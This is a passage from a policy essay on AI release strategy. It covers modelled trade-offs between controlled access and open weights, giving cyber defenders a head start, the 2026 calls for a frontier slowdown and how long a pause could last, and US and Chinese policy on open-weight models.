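The percentages are shares of the input combinations tested, not probabilities. Commey chose a range for each input and spread the combinations evenly across the ranges, so a world with a lot of opportunistic misuse counts as much as one with very little, even if one is more likely. Controlled access is best in 32.3% of combinations with wider ranges, close to the 33.4% for safeguarded open weights, but in only 7.7% with narrower ranges.

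Controlled access is best in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it is in the highest. Its share falls from 25.8% to 12.7% as the harm from failures of central control increases, for example if someone breaks into the provider or a government takes it over. The model therefore represents the worry about concentrated power with a number that somebody has to guess.

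Nobody has measured how much harm opportunists would do with a given AI model or how quickly defenders turn access into protection, and Commey lists both among the missing data. Commey's model also starts after the lab has built its AI, so it leaves out any effect of release on how fast rivals build the next one.

### Giving defenders a head start

Landolt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about timing with a different model. In their model, a lab decides when to give its new AI to a defender and an attacker, who then compete over software flaws in weekly rounds. The defender has to find a flaw, then write, test and publish a fix, which users take another nine weeks to install. The attacker can either find the flaw and turn it into a working attack or learn from the published fix.

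Each step has a weekly probability of success that depends on the player's AI. If the probability is p, the step takes 1/p weeks on average. Landolt and colleagues put the probabilities for the attacker's two steps at 0.31 and 0.26 with Claude Mythos Preview, so the attacker needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7 weeks on average. The table shows the same calculation for both sides for a single flaw. A player without Mythos Preview uses Claude Opus 4.6.

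| Who has Mythos Preview | Attack is ready after | Fix comes out after |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Only the defender | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Neither side | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |

In this model, the defender finishes first only if it has the better AI, so the gap between the two sides matters more than the level of capability they share. When both sides moved from GPT-4o, a much older model, to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34, while the defender's expected loss hardly changed (13.8 to 13.2). With two flaws to fix, the best policy was to give the defender a 24-week head start, which cut the loss by about 3.5.

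Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to the defender's longer list of steps, but it also depends on their assumption that AI has improved faster at attacking than at fixing. With their figures for GPT-4o, the attacker needs about 39 weeks and the defender 35, so the defender finishes first even without a head start. The attacker finishes first only with the newer models.

Those estimates came from five simulated security experts, each of them GPT-5.1 with different instructions. When Landolt and colleagues varied the estimates within the range of the experts' disagreement, a head start was still best in 80% to 95% of cases. This test assumes that the simulated experts are roughly right. The 24 weeks also depend on how much is lost by waiting, which Landolt and colleagues had to choose a value for because there are no public data on it.

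Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the public could use the model. This is good evidence that a head start can help a large, well-organised defender, but a volunteer who maintains a small program might not get early access.

A closed lab can keep a head start going only until an open developer publishes a model that is just as good. Twenty-four weeks is about five and a half months, in the middle of the present lag for hacking, so there is just about enough time. Commey's model gives a rough idea of what a shorter lag would cost. If defenders put protection in place at rate μ, the chance that they do so within τ years and before adversaries find a substitute is

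μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

With μ = 2.5 and λ_S = 0.95, defenders have a 42% chance of success with a three-month head start and 58% with 24 weeks. Each extra month of lag helps them, but by less than the month before. Even with an unlimited head start, they would succeed only 72% of the time, because some adversaries find a substitute first.

### Calls for a slowdown

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing down automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Meta chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). The statement says that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but it doesn't call for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international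 coordination to pace automated research*).

The signatories wanted government help because a lab that slows down alone loses ground to the others, a problem described in the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* reports that staff at Mistral, which publishes open weights, also signed, and it lists no Chinese company among the signatories' employers.

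In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He added that progress "will still seem fast". The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, according to Parekh. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed a slowdown two days earlier.

Leavy (2026) criticized the proposal in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agreed with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thought he had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead more than he had shown it. A small lead on a benchmark doesn't by itself lead to military domination, since factories, energy and alliances matter too.

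Others questioned Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down, and objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Albergotti (2026) argued in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that a race to build ever bigger models may not appeal to investors.

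The White House accord of September 29, which President Trump called "morally binding", did little to settle this question. Trump signed it with Amodei, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's findings.

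Huang could sign because the accord doesn't call for anybody to slow down. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Amazon didn't sign, so the accord leaves out the developers of most of the strongest open-weight models. Even if the signatories turned it into an agreement to pause, those four could keep developing their models.

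### How long could a pause last?

If the leaders stopped improving their models today, a follower three months behind would draw level in about three months, provided it kept up its usual pace. If the leaders only slowed down, it would take longer. With a lag of L months and leaders moving at a fraction p of their usual speed, the follower draws level after

L / (1 − p)

months. The table shows the result for a lag of three months.

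| Leaders' speed | Months until the follower draws level | Leaders' progress by then, in months at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 3 | 0 |
| 50% | 6 | 3 |
| 75% | 12 | 9 |
| 90% | 30 | 27 |

In every row, the leaders are three months behind where they would have been. They have only a three-month lead to use up, whether they do so quickly or slowly.

By this measure, Anthropic has made a substantial sacrifice. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its weights better and improve its alignment work. Six weeks is nearly half of the best open-weight model's 93-day lag in early December. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Each wait should set its progress back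 by less than two weeks, because its researchers can keep working with the previous model.

Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial because American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". So if Anthropic pauses alone, its closed rivals threaten its lead at least as much as open developers do. Open developers become the main threat only if all the American frontier labs slow down together.

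### If followers depend on copying

The three-month estimate assumes that the follower keeps its usual pace, but a follower that copies the leaders will run out of things to copy. Suppose a share s of its normal progress comes from its own research. The rest comes from copying, which slows down in proportion as the gap closes. During a full stop by the leaders, the follower then draws level after

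L × ln(1/s) / (1 − s)

months, and from then on it advances only through its own research.

| Share from own research | Months until level, if L = 3 | Pace afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly all | 3.0 | nearly its usual pace |
| 50% | 4.2 | half |
| 25% | 5.5 | a quarter |
| 10% | 7.7 | a tenth |
| None | never | none |

Each advance might instead take three months to copy. The follower would still be level with the leaders after three months, because it would already be working on everything they had done. It would then slow to the pace of its own research, as in the table. A follower that gets 10% of its progress from its own research would need about ten months to move ahead of the leaders by one month's normal progress.

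A pause could therefore last considerably longer than the lag, but only if the leaders can accept a rival that is level with them or slightly ahead. Leavy and Bauschard would presumably disagree about whether the leaders can accept that.

Nobody knows s for any company. Copying probably contributes a lot to followers' progress, since Kimi K2.5 caught up with GPT-5 quickly, but Moonshot and DeepSeek also have good ideas of their own. A pause could also change s. Investors would have more reason to fund a follower that might take first place, and researchers who disliked the pause could leave a frontier lab to join it.

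Unreleased models can also extend the leaders' advantage. If the leaders' internal models are two months ahead of their public ones, and followers can copy only the public ones, a follower that matches the public models is still two months behind.

Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making superintelligence safe needs many years of slowdown. Since America's lead over China is far shorter than that, he thinks the two countries probably need an agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate one. Dario Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small.

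The disagreement over open release is mainly about how much safety research can be done in a few months. If six months would be enough, the leading labs could nearly manage it alone, provided they were lucky and their followers depended on copying them. If it takes five years, it hardly matters whether the followers are three months behind or nine.

### How much of this is due to openness?

A Chinese company three months behind the frontier could undo a slowdown even if its model were closed. Open release adds to the problem by helping other followers, as when Moonshot built Kimi K2 on DeepSeek's design. It also lets dangerous capabilities keep spreading during a pause to anyone with enough hardware, even if nobody builds a more capable model.

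But openness should make a slowdown easier in one way, because a follower that publishes its models hides less than one that keeps everything inside the company. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to slow down together. American and British officials can download and test Moonshot's models, so they know fairly well how far behind its published work is, though Moonshot may have better models that it hasn't released.

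### What the two governments allow

Commey reviewed official American and Chinese documents published up to July 24, 2026, and found that both governments encourage open models. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 supports open-weight models and wider access to compute. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 lets national security agencies adapt open-source systems when ordinary commercial access doesn't suit them. It also directs them to ensure that no vendor can switch off or substantially change a system they depend on, which reflects the government's own concern about concentrated power.

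The US government has instead tried to slow Chinese developers by restricting their supply of chips. But until January 2026 the Commerce Department presumed it would refuse exports to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, and it now considers them case by case. More chips would let Chinese followers do more of their own research, which would shorten any pause. Chip controls also don't affect model weights that a Chinese company has already trained.

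China regulates AI services more tightly than model weights. Its 2023 rules make companies that offer AI to the Chinese public responsible for content, privacy and labelling, and some services must pass a security assessment. The rules don't cover research or a company's internal use, and they give Beijing no power over copies of the weights abroad. China's 2025 action plan on global AI governance calls for cross-border open-source communities. At a conference in July 2026, the chair's statement endorsed "responsible" open-source ecosystems, so official support is conditional, at least in its wording.

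The American debate over open weights intensified that month. Anthropic didn't sign a public letter defending them and published its own position three days later. According to Willison, the company said it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", but wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation. If distillation matters as much as Anthropic thinks, a successful crackdown would slow followers' copying, give the leaders more time, and protect Anthropic's business.

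An American ban on publishing weights would currently do little to lengthen the lag, because the best open-weight model is Chinese. A Chinese ban would lengthen it much more, because the best open-weight model still available would be Ergo, which lags by nearly six months.
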